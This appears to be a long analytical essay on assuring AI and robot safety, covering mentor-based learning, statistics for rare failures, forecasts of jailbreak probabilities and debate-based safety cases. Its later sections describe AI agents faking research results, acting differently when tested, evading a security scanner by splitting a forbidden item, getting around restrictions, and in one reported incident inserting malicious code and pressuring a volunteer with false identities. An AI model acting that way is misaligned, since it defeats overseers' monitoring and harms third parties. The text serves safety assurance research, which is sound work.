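Whether local generalization holds depends on how the system represents situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped for every spot over 3 millimetres, a representation that records only size would treat these two spots as similar despite their very different risks, and a better representation would separate them.

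The algorithm needs only the distance from the present situation to the nearest relevant one in its record, not the representation itself. That amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. A dry pavement and one with black ice can look the same in a camera image. On the ice, a robot that measures distance between images would find a close match in its record and take the action that was safe on the dry pavement, without asking for help.

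If departing from the mentor's action even once can be fatal in any situation, the robot must never make a mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve this in general if the fraction of steps on which it asks for help shrinks to zero, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class of finite VC dimension and the situations are spread out.

The learnability assumption can also fail without anyone noticing. An operator who gets tired may slow down for a pedestrian in the morning but not in the same situation in the evening. No fixed policy describes that behavior, so the theorem does not apply.

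### Actions that change what comes next

The original model compares the learner and the mentor in the same situations. If a robot takes a wrong turn into a blocked alley, even the mentor may have no good action left there, and the robot's regret for the later rounds is then small. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by comparing the learner's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same start. The learner must now earn reward as well as survive. The paper also allows infinitely many states and irreversible actions, and it never resets the learner.

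The proof builds the learner up in stages:

1. It begins with a standard learner that sees the correct action after every round. If the learner sees it only after a random fraction of rounds, it makes more mistakes, but still a limited number.
2. Adding the check for unfamiliar situations turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe, as in the earlier algorithm.
3. Any learner that avoids catastrophe in every environment of the required kind also earns almost as much reward as the mentor.

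The last step applies only to learners whose risk is close to the mentor's under *every* definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization. One such definition counts leaving the mentor's likely path as a catastrophe. This excludes a robot that parks and earns nothing, even though parking avoids catastrophe in the usual sense. If a learner's excess risk is at most 0.01 under every such definition, its run is unlikely to diverge from the mentor's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so over 10,000 rounds its expected reward is at most about 100 units below the mentor's.

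The final guarantee, that the average shortfall in reward goes to zero, resembles the average guarantee but does limit irreversible losses. The learner is compared with a separate run by the mentor, so the shortfall includes the reward that a working robot would have earned in later rounds. Suppose the mentor earns 1 in every round and the learner falls short by 0.01 per round on average, or 100 over 10,000 rounds. A robot destroyed in the first half of the run loses at least 5,000, so the chance of this is at most 2 per cent.

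### Bayesian learners that ask for help

A learner can also decide when to ask by keeping a probability for each possible model of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that collects its most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95 per cent. It then picks the plan with the best worst case across those models. It asks the mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero, or if a rough estimate suggests that the mentor could do much better.

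For any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to anticipate the event, but it must be no harder to compute than the agent's models allow. The proof compares the true world with a model that is identical until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence can distinguish the two before the event, so the model does not lose probability relative to the true world. If β is high enough, the agent includes this model among those it considers, and any plan that would cause the event has a worst case of zero.

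The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the true world a probability of 0.1 and the twin a thousandth of that. To keep the chance of causing the event below 1 per cent, β must be 0.999999. The argument also applies to harmless events, such as the first delivery to a new street, so the agent needs the mentor to make that delivery first. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and its chance of asking for help goes to zero, but Cohen and Hutter don't give convergence rates for either result. Computing the agent's beliefs is also intractable except for very simple sets of models.

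Kosoy obtains rates by assuming a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses. The advisor must be "sane", meaning they never take an action that destroys long-term value and always have at least a small chance of taking the best one. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the theory had the stronger requirement that the best action be the advisor's most likely choice.

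Kosoy's agent regularly samples a hypothesis from its beliefs and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the agent lets the advisor decide and learns from what they do. If the agent plans over a horizon of H rounds, its regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of handovers like H^(1/4), so both become small relative to H. Guaranteeing the same average regret with twice as many hypotheses requires a horizon about 64 times as long.

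This agent can do much better than its advisor, because it is measured against the best possible policy. An extension, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, covers dangers that the advisor cannot avert alone. Its example works like a combination lock on a device that may go off at any step. If the code has 50 binary digits and the chance of the device going off is about one in 300 million per step, an advisor who enters digits at random needs around 10¹⁵ steps, so the device will almost certainly go off first. But the agent starts with a short list of candidate codes, which it enters while relying on the advisor to recognize the right one. As codes get longer and the device becomes less likely to go off at each step, the bound on the agent's chance of catastrophe slowly goes to zero.

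An alternative to asking for help is to train a model of the trusted person and keep the system's behaviour close to that model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this does not reliably restrain a capable system if the model is a Bayesian predictor of the person.

### Slow, mistaken and unsafe mentors

All these methods assume that the answer arrives before the robot has to act. If an operator needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in that time. The car therefore needs a safe way to wait, such as the backup action of a safety filter, and must ask while that action is still available. Questions also tend to come in bursts. On the first snowy morning of the year, for example, a hundred robots may call the same operator at once.

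The mentor may also be unable to judge what they see. Cohen and Hutter raise this objection to schemes in which a person watches the system and steps in, since the person may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter's agent and Plaut and colleagues' learner only ask the mentor to show what they would do, which is easier than evaluating a machine's plan. Kosoy's lock example, however, requires the advisor to recognize a good plan when the agent presents one. A system could also influence the person it asks. MIRI, a research institute for AI safety, reports that under certain assumptions Kosoy's method prevents tampering with the advice and the reward.

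A mistaken mentor is more dangerous than a slow one, because the robot repeats the mistake. Suppose the advisor safely crosses a road at a spot where each crossing has a one in a thousand chance of a fatal collision. Kosoy's agent concludes that the spot is safe, because it assumes a sane advisor would not cross at an unsafe one. If the agent then crosses there 10,000 times, a fatal collision is almost certain. Plaut and colleagues' learner may copy the same habit, and its regret would be zero because the mentor would have done no better.

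Plaut and colleagues concede that their guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is bound to fail eventually. They recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application altogether. The operator therefore needs to show that the mentor's risk of failing over the whole run is low enough.

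## How much evidence would show that a catastrophe is unlikely?

Whether the operator relies on a mentor, a safety filter or the robot alone, they need to limit the probability of *any* catastrophe during the whole deployment. Suppose the delivery robot will run for 10,000 rounds, and the operator accepts at most a 1 per cent chance that it kills someone in that time. By the union bound, it is enough to show that the chance in each round is at most

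0.01/10,000 = 1 × 10⁻⁶

The average guarantee cannot give the probability of a catastrophe, because it limits only the losses that actually occur and its proof uses no probabilities. To infer that probability from past rounds, the operator has to assume something about how those rounds relate to future ones. The simplest assumption is that every round, in testing and in deployment, is an independent trial with the same probability p of a death.

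### The rule of three

Under this assumption, the chance of n rounds without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test of n rounds ends without a death, the operator can look for the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. It gives an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence, because a robot with a higher p would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of killing someone during the test.

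To bring the limit down to one in a million, the operator needs 3 million rounds without a death. In general, a claim of less than a 1 per cent chance of failure over the next T rounds requires 3/n ≤ 0.01/T, or

n ≥ 300T

The test must therefore last 300 times as long as the deployment. At one round per second, a deployment of 10,000 rounds takes just under three hours and its test takes about 35 days. For a deployment of one year, the test would take one robot 300 years. If someone dies during the test, it must last about 474 times as long as the deployment.

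As with the car's error bounds, the operator can weaken the independence assumption by counting each whole run of 10,000 rounds as one trial. The operator then needs 299 clean runs to put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance of a fatal run. That is 2.99 million rounds, almost the same number as when each round counts as a trial.

A test without failures is weak evidence of safety if it has too few trials to be likely to produce one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how AI models behave when a tool occasionally fails, included failure rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, with 50 trials in each test condition. At 1 in 1,000, about 95 per cent of conditions will contain no failure. In the study's first run, all 90 conditions at these three rates had no failures, and a graph of the combined results would have made the effect under study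 seem to disappear.

### Testing aircraft software

The 300T requirement is a serious obstacle for engineers whose systems must almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. The mean time to failure of such a system is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

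Engineers usually fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults cause failures less and less often, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

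Engineers can also build two separate checks and multiply their failure rates. If each check misses one danger in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss one danger in a million. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the misses may not be independent because some inputs are harder than others. When one check fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other check is more likely to fail too.

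Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record should lead an observer to expect. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only one half. This formula requires 990,000 clean rounds for a 99 per cent chance that the delivery robot survives the next 10,000. The rule of three requires about three times as many, because it uses an upper bound on the failure rate, while this formula averages over possible rates.

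In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the lowest failure probability testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject later readings of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. With enough simulated trials, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program checking the results can detect a failure.

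### Starting from earlier evidence

Assessors usually have some opinion about a system before they test it. A simple design, a mathematical proof about the code, or a long record in a similar product may give them good reason to think that the system has no dangerous fault. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such a belief with the results of a test that found no failures. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable assumptions consistent with them.

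In the simplest case, the assessor states only the probability F that the system has no fault, so that it will never fail under the conditions of use. If it does have a fault, its failure rate p could be anything. After n clean rounds, the probability that the next T rounds are also clean is

[F + (1 − F)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵀ] / [F + (1 − F)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The assessor then uses the value of p that makes this probability lowest. That value is neither very high nor very low, because a fault with a high failure rate would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a fault with a very low rate would be unlikely to cause a failure later.

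Suppose F is 90 per cent and the delivery robot has completed 10,000 rounds without a death. The worst-case failure rate is then about 7 in 100,000, and the probability that the next 10,000 rounds are also free of deaths is at least 97.4 per cent. Under the rule of three alone, the chance of a death in those rounds could be as high as 95 per cent.

The table shows how many clean rounds the robot needs for a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10,000 without killing anyone.

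| Prior probability of no fault | Clean rounds needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1.1 million |
| 50% | about 272,000 |
| 90% | about 34,000 |
| 99% | none |

In the last row, the prior belief already implies the claim, so the test is not needed to support it. The method reduces testing only to the extent that the assessor has independent grounds for the prior, and treating p conservatively does not correct an overconfident F. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a development method's past success supports only modest confidence in its next product. If a company's method has produced eight sufficiently reliable products out of eight, an observer who started with no opinion should give the ninth a 90 per cent chance of being sufficiently reliable.

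A single failure can also reduce the guaranteed chance of future success to zero. It proves that the system has a fault, and the assessor may have stated nothing about the failure rates of faulty systems. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how an assessor can avoid this by also stating how likely the failure rate is to fall within each of several ranges. Being conservative within those ranges requires many more clean uses. To support a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 uses succeed, an assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 clean uses, while one who states only how much of that belief falls in each of three ranges needs 46,861.

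All these figures still assume that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor also include doubts about this assumption. In their example of a protection system for a nuclear power plant, they find that assuming independence can make the assessment "extremely optimistic". The same could happen with the delivery robot if its brakes fail only in certain weather, because 3 million rounds over 35 days sample only 35 days of weather, and those days may all be alike.

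### Extrapolating from near misses

Analysts can also reduce testing by learning from events less severe than the catastrophe. *Extreme-value theory* is the branch of statistics that studies the largest or smallest values in a sample. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far tails of many distributions take one of a few simple shapes. An analyst can fit such a shape to the most extreme observations and extend it to events that have not yet occurred.

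Suppose the robot records its distance to the nearest person in each of 100,000 rounds. The distance is below 1 metre in 100 rounds and below 0.75 metres in 10. If each further reduction of 0.25 metres also makes such rounds ten times rarer, contact occurs once in 10 million rounds, and the chance of a collision over 10,000 rounds is 0.1 per cent. The operator needs only 100,000 rounds of testing to make this estimate.

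This estimate is based on only ten rounds with a closest distance below 0.75 metres, out of 100 below 1 metre. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 5 to 18 per cent. The estimate multiplies by the share four times, so the chance of contact per round could be anywhere from 6 in a billion to one in a million. This range doesn't include the possibility that the pattern changes at close distances. Pedestrians may jump aside at half a metre, which would make contact rarer than estimated, or the robot may not have room to brake at that distance, which would make contact more common.

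Such an extrapolation is hard to check because it concerns a region with almost no data. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of the field, makes this point and adds that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit it, does not work there. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) proposes a partial check that predicts each of the largest observations from the less extreme ones and compares the prediction with what happened. The robot's operator could use this check on the ten closest passes, but it would not test the step from those passes to a collision.

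Near misses help estimate the chance of a catastrophe only if failures lie at the end of a measurable scale. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no such scale, because it fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some stress becomes too great. For example, a navigation program may work at every distance and speed but fail, with no earlier near misses, when a message arrives while the map is changing.

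*SCARCE* (2026) tries to construct a scale for AI models. It scores each case by how close the model's internal representation is to those of known failures, then estimates the chance of failure through a series of increasingly rare intermediate events. A one-in-a-million chance can be split into six steps with a one-in-ten chance each, and each step needs far fewer samples than estimating the full probability directly. The estimate depends on the score, and a kind of failure that doesn't resemble the known ones may not score highly.

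### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Language models do provide such a scale, because they choose their answers partly at random. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Researchers can measure or estimate it even if the model has never complied during testing.

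The method uses extreme-value theory to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the most dangerous query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the most dangerous in 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. In practice, the method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

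For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make it, then used small subsets of the queries to forecast the worst query in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten, and 34 per cent of all forecasts were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

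They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would match a specified harmful text, which is close to what the robot's operator needs to know. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. With an error of that size, a forecast 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe could mean a true chance of 2 per cent. The method is still useful for comparing models or deciding where to look for problems, but a developer using it to support a strict limit would have to leave a very large margin.

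In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because sampling thousands of full answers to each query took too much computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use *importance sampling* to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, they count that answer as one hundredth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

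The correction works only if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can become very unstable or collapse if the unsafe version rarely produces some of them. An analyst could then sample many harmful answers of one kind while missing the kind that makes up most of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also show why a belief that a model is fault-free would be hard to defend. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model trained to refuse them. 1.6 per cent of the requests succeeded when they took only the model's most likely answer, but 74 per cent succeeded at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

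The probabilities also depended heavily on wording. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19 per cent for the most dangerous of 25 ordinary rewordings.

Angell and colleagues then used the estimates for 30 per cent of the reworded queries to forecast the worst risk among the other 70 per cent, and the forecasts were close. This test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the second set was only about twice as large as the first and came from the same pool. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the forecasting method to AI agents and trains them so that developers can learn more about their worst case in deployment from a few new tasks. Better forecasts would help a developer decide whether to release an agent, but they do not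 by themselves make its failures rarer.

All these methods require testers to define the failure in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead puts an upper limit on the total probability of all types of failure that testers have not yet seen. A large number of types seen exactly once suggests that many others remain to be found. The paper tested its limit by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 recorded coding sessions. Every draw came from the same collection, so the test did not show whether the limit holds when users bring new kinds of work.

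### When the test differs from the deployment

A clean record is evidence of safety only under the conditions tested. Suppose the delivery robot completes 3 million rounds on dry pavements, but 1 per cent of its rounds in deployment will be on ice. The test gives no upper bound on the chance of a death on ice. If that chance is 1 per cent per round, a run of 10,000 rounds, with 100 on ice, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one death. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no general way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Jones and colleagues do not study changes in the mix of queries, although people who want harmful answers will adapt their queries to the model.

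The average rule changes the conditions the robot operates in. If the robot passes its test with λ near 1 metre per second and the rule then raises λ to 5 after a quiet period, the test record has no data on driving at the new speed. To rely on the record, an operator must keep λ within the tested range.

Repairs and updates raise a similar problem, because a new version is a different system. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright which shows that, when a fault is repaired after a failure in testing, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start counting clean rounds from zero. Even that assumption can be too generous, since a repair can introduce a worse fault.

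More testing cannot rule out that a system behaves safely in tests but dangerously in deployment. Suppose an assessor gives a 90 per cent chance that a system is safe, 5 per cent that it has an ordinary fault, and 5 per cent that it is dangerous only in deployment. A longer clean record makes the ordinary fault less likely, but it cannot distinguish between the other two possibilities because the record is certain to be clean under both. However long the test, the chance that the system is safe never rises above 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 per cent, and the chance that it is dangerous only in deployment rises from 5 towards 5.3 per cent.

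This can happen without any intention to deceive. A robot trained in a simulator may have learned to rely on something that exists only in the simulator. A capable system could also recognize that it is being tested, or cause harm that the test cannot detect. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that harm could go undetected in their own method, which uses another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. To reduce the 5 per cent, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as tests that the system cannot tell apart from real use, or an understanding of how it chooses its actions. Records from deployment would also help, but a catastrophe during deployment would cause real harm.

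## What can an average bound support in a safety argument?

Engineers in safety-critical industries present their evidence in a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An average bound can support such an argument by limiting how many errors the system makes. The argument must also show that this many errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, no matter when in the run they occur.

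### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a deployment as *low-stakes* if no small number of decisions can do much damage, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. Under this assumption, developers can deal with unfamiliar situations by retraining. The system may make poor decisions for a while after conditions change, but the developers train it on the new cases before the damage becomes serious.

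In the formal version, ρ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the final result, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The delay k is the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of any one of them. The comparison is with an *aligned* system, one that acts as its developers intend. Over T decisions, the total shortfall should be at most of order

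ρk√T

The delay multiplies the harm because the system can repeat the same mistake up to k times before an update corrects it.

Suppose the delivery robot can earn up to 1 unit of value per round, its worst decision loses 1 unit, and its operator retrains it every 10 rounds. Ignoring the constant factor, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000, a tenth of the most the robot could earn. Over a million rounds, the shortfall is 10,000, or a hundredth of the most it could earn.

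Now suppose that one decision can kill someone, and that a death counts as a loss of 1,000,000 units, as in the earlier example. The product ρk is then 10 million, a thousand times everything the robot could earn in 10,000 rounds. The formula still shrinks relative to T, but it takes 10¹⁶ rounds to fall to a tenth of the value at stake. At one round per second, that is over 300 million years.

When losses are irreversible, the formula gives no useful guarantee, however long the run. A robot destroyed in the first round loses everything it would have earned later, so ρ is about T, and ρk√T is larger than the total value of the run. A designer cannot avoid this by recording the destruction as a single loss of 1, because ρ by definition includes all the later consequences of a decision.

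Even in a low-stakes deployment, the formula is a goal and has not been proved for present AI systems. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, provably keeps the shortfall to order √T if the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), but the loss of a neural network is not convex.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the low-stakes setting to outline a full safety argument. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In its scenario, an AI company has an agent that does AI research and could sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

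The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send in a question, let the agent work for a fixed period such as 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. Each run would replace one to two weeks of human work, and the agent may be somewhat better at research than the people who check it.

The developers therefore train the agent through *debate*. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a model of a human judge decides who won, and the winner gets the reward. In the version Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The aim is to make answering honestly the most rewarding strategy, even on questions the judge could not answer alone.

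The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. With those strategies, the agent makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the share of mistakes at or below a somewhat larger figure, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claims 1 to 3 amount to an average bound, and Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong argument for them. Claim 1 requires evidence that the agent is not deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward, and there is no robust method yet for obtaining it. Claim 2 requires human judgements without large systematic errors. Random errors should cancel out during training, but the agent can learn to exploit a bias that all the judges share.

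Claim 4 connects the error rate to harm through Z, the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. The agent must be unable to take Z bad actions in one run. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, and rely on the deployment conditions to keep Z high.

One of these conditions is a final check on the paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. But the debates are not independent, because a paper that exploits a bias in the judge will probably pass all of them.

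Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the bound for losses of different sizes. The total shortfall is of order

ρk√T + ρε′T

The added term, ρε′T, covers the mistakes that remain after training. There are up to ε′T of them, and each can cause a loss of up to ρ. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.005, this term is 50 after 10,000 decisions, compared with 1,000 for ρk√T. Both are 20,000 after 4 million decisions, and from then on ρε′T is larger. The bound on the average shortfall therefore levels off at ρε′ instead of going to zero. If one mistake can cause a loss of 1,000,000, that level is 5,000 per decision.

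Buhl and colleagues state that the argument works only in low-stakes contexts. When a few errors can do great harm, claim 4 is false by definition. Claim 3 also fails, because retraining comes too late to stop an agent that behaved well in training but behaves differently in deployment. They expect the low-stakes assumption will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, but they hope that earlier systems, under careful confinement, could meet it while researching how to make later systems safe.

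Buhl and colleagues also suggest extending the method. Developers could apply debate to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out, and let the agent choose among several. Correction would then come before the harm, which the average rule cannot achieve. They think this might repair claim 3 but would only partly repair claim 4, since some bad candidates would still pass.

### A run of 1,000 actions

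Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and has an error rate of 0.5 per cent, so it makes five errors per run on average. The danger depends on Z and on how the errors are distributed.

If each action independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of being an error, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a run contains at least Z errors, the number that makes it harmful. An agent that chooses when to make its errors can do much more harm with the same average of five errors per run. If Z = 20, it can make 20 errors in every fourth run and none in the others. Because each harmful run needs at least Z errors, at most 5/Z of runs can be harmful.

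| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run, independent errors | Highest share of harmful runs, errors placed by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00003% | 25% |
| 10 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 100% |

At two runs a day and Z = 20, independent errors would cause an unacceptable outcome about once in 4,400 years, while an adversary could cause one every two days. The error rate is 0.5 per cent in both cases, so a safety case that reports only this rate does not distinguish between the two.

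A stricter bound removes most of this difference. If the agent makes at most five errors in *every* run, not just on average across runs, even an adversary cannot reach 20 errors in one run. The bound must cover the same period in which Z bad actions could do their damage, because a bound over 4,000 actions would allow 20 errors, which can all fall in one run.

Resetting the datacentre must also separate the runs completely. If the agent can continue in one run what it started in an earlier one, five errors per run add up to 20 over four runs. Buhl and colleagues point out that an agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because each can expect the others to reason as it does.

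With Z = 1, the stricter bound does not help, because one of the five permitted errors is enough to cause an unacceptable outcome. To limit the chance of that outcome to 1 per cent per run, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000, 500 times lower than the stricter bound. By the rule of three, supporting that rate takes about 300,000 independent test actions without an error.

Experts estimate Z by working out how an agent might cause harm, and they may overlook a route that takes fewer bad actions. Z can also change during deployment. Buhl and colleagues add that continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm. If Z falls from 20 to 5, the limit of five errors no longer rules out an unacceptable outcome, even though the agent's error rate has not changed.

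### Errors before the next update

An agent may also meet a new kind of task and fail at every step until the next update. With a delay of k actions, this can add as many as k errors to the five that the error rate allows. The total can reach 15 at k = 10, which is below Z = 20, but it can reach 20 at k = 15. Two bursts of 10 errors in the same run would bring it to 25.

If the bound comes from the average rule for λ, the slack already allows a burst of losses. With the delivery robot's slack of 11, the rule permits 5 + 11 = 16 full losses over 1,000 rounds at this target. A reporting delay of four rounds raises the limit to 20.

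Developers can shorten the delay by stopping a system instead of retraining it. OpenAI has built a control that stops further model outputs within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report from November 2026. An agent that takes one action per second could still take 35 actions before it stops. The 35 seconds also do not include the time it takes to notice the problem.

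### Are the remaining errors the harmless ones?

A defender of the debate method can reply that assuming the worst case is too pessimistic. Human judges may be much better at spotting dangerous errors than trivial ones, so the errors that remain after training may be mostly trivial. Buhl and colleagues consider this plausible. If it is true, an error rate of 0.5 per cent could be acceptable even when a single severe error would not be.

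Some evidence supports monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods and sometimes got around restrictions. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, and replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

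But one of those low-severity actions was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before it ran, so a reviewer who judges severity by the outcome will call it minor. It may not be minor if judged by what the command could have done, and reviewers of a safety case need to use that standard because the same command may not time out again.

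Showing that the remaining errors are harmless also takes as much data as showing that severe errors are rare. Suppose again that the agent makes five errors per run and that the developers accept a 1 per cent chance per run of a severe one. At most one in 500 of the remaining errors can be severe. By the rule of three, a reviewer would need to examine about 1,500 errors without finding a severe one. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, collecting 1,500 errors takes 300,000 actions, the same number as before.

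The reviewer would also have to recognize the errors, and the errors that remain after debate training are mainly those the judges missed. A sample of accidental errors cannot show what an adversary would do. An agent that wanted to cause harm would look for severe errors the judges cannot detect, which is the main failure Buhl and colleagues consider under claim 4.

### Small harms that add up

Harms that are each too small to matter can also become serious in large numbers. An average bound handles this well if the harms simply add up. If each error costs $10 and 0.5 per cent of a billion actions are errors, the total cost is $50 million, and the operator can decide in advance whether to accept it.

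The bound is much less useful when the harm comes from a combination of actions. OpenAI's long-running model once got past a security scanner by splitting a forbidden item into pieces and reassembling them later. OpenAI concludes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. A loss function that scores one action at a time might assign zero loss to every step.

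The definition of Z counts *individually* bad actions. If a series of acceptable-looking actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome, then Z is 0, and no error rate is low enough. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research papers that contain no false statements but mislead in small ways over a long period, and they say that catching such errors may take other methods. The developers could score whole sequences instead of single actions, but a run of 1,000 actions would then yield only one score, so estimating the error rate would take far more runs.

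### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

An incident at AISI itself in July 2026 showed how little one can learn about severity from a rate. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organizations on the live internet.

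The 10 runs are 8 per cent of the total. If each run took 1,000 actions, the 19 unsanctioned actions would be 0.016 per cent of all actions, about a thirtieth of the error rate in the calculation above.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it says several cases came close to causing harm, which was prevented by human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. If the volunteer had approved the code, the number of unsanctioned actions would have been almost the same.

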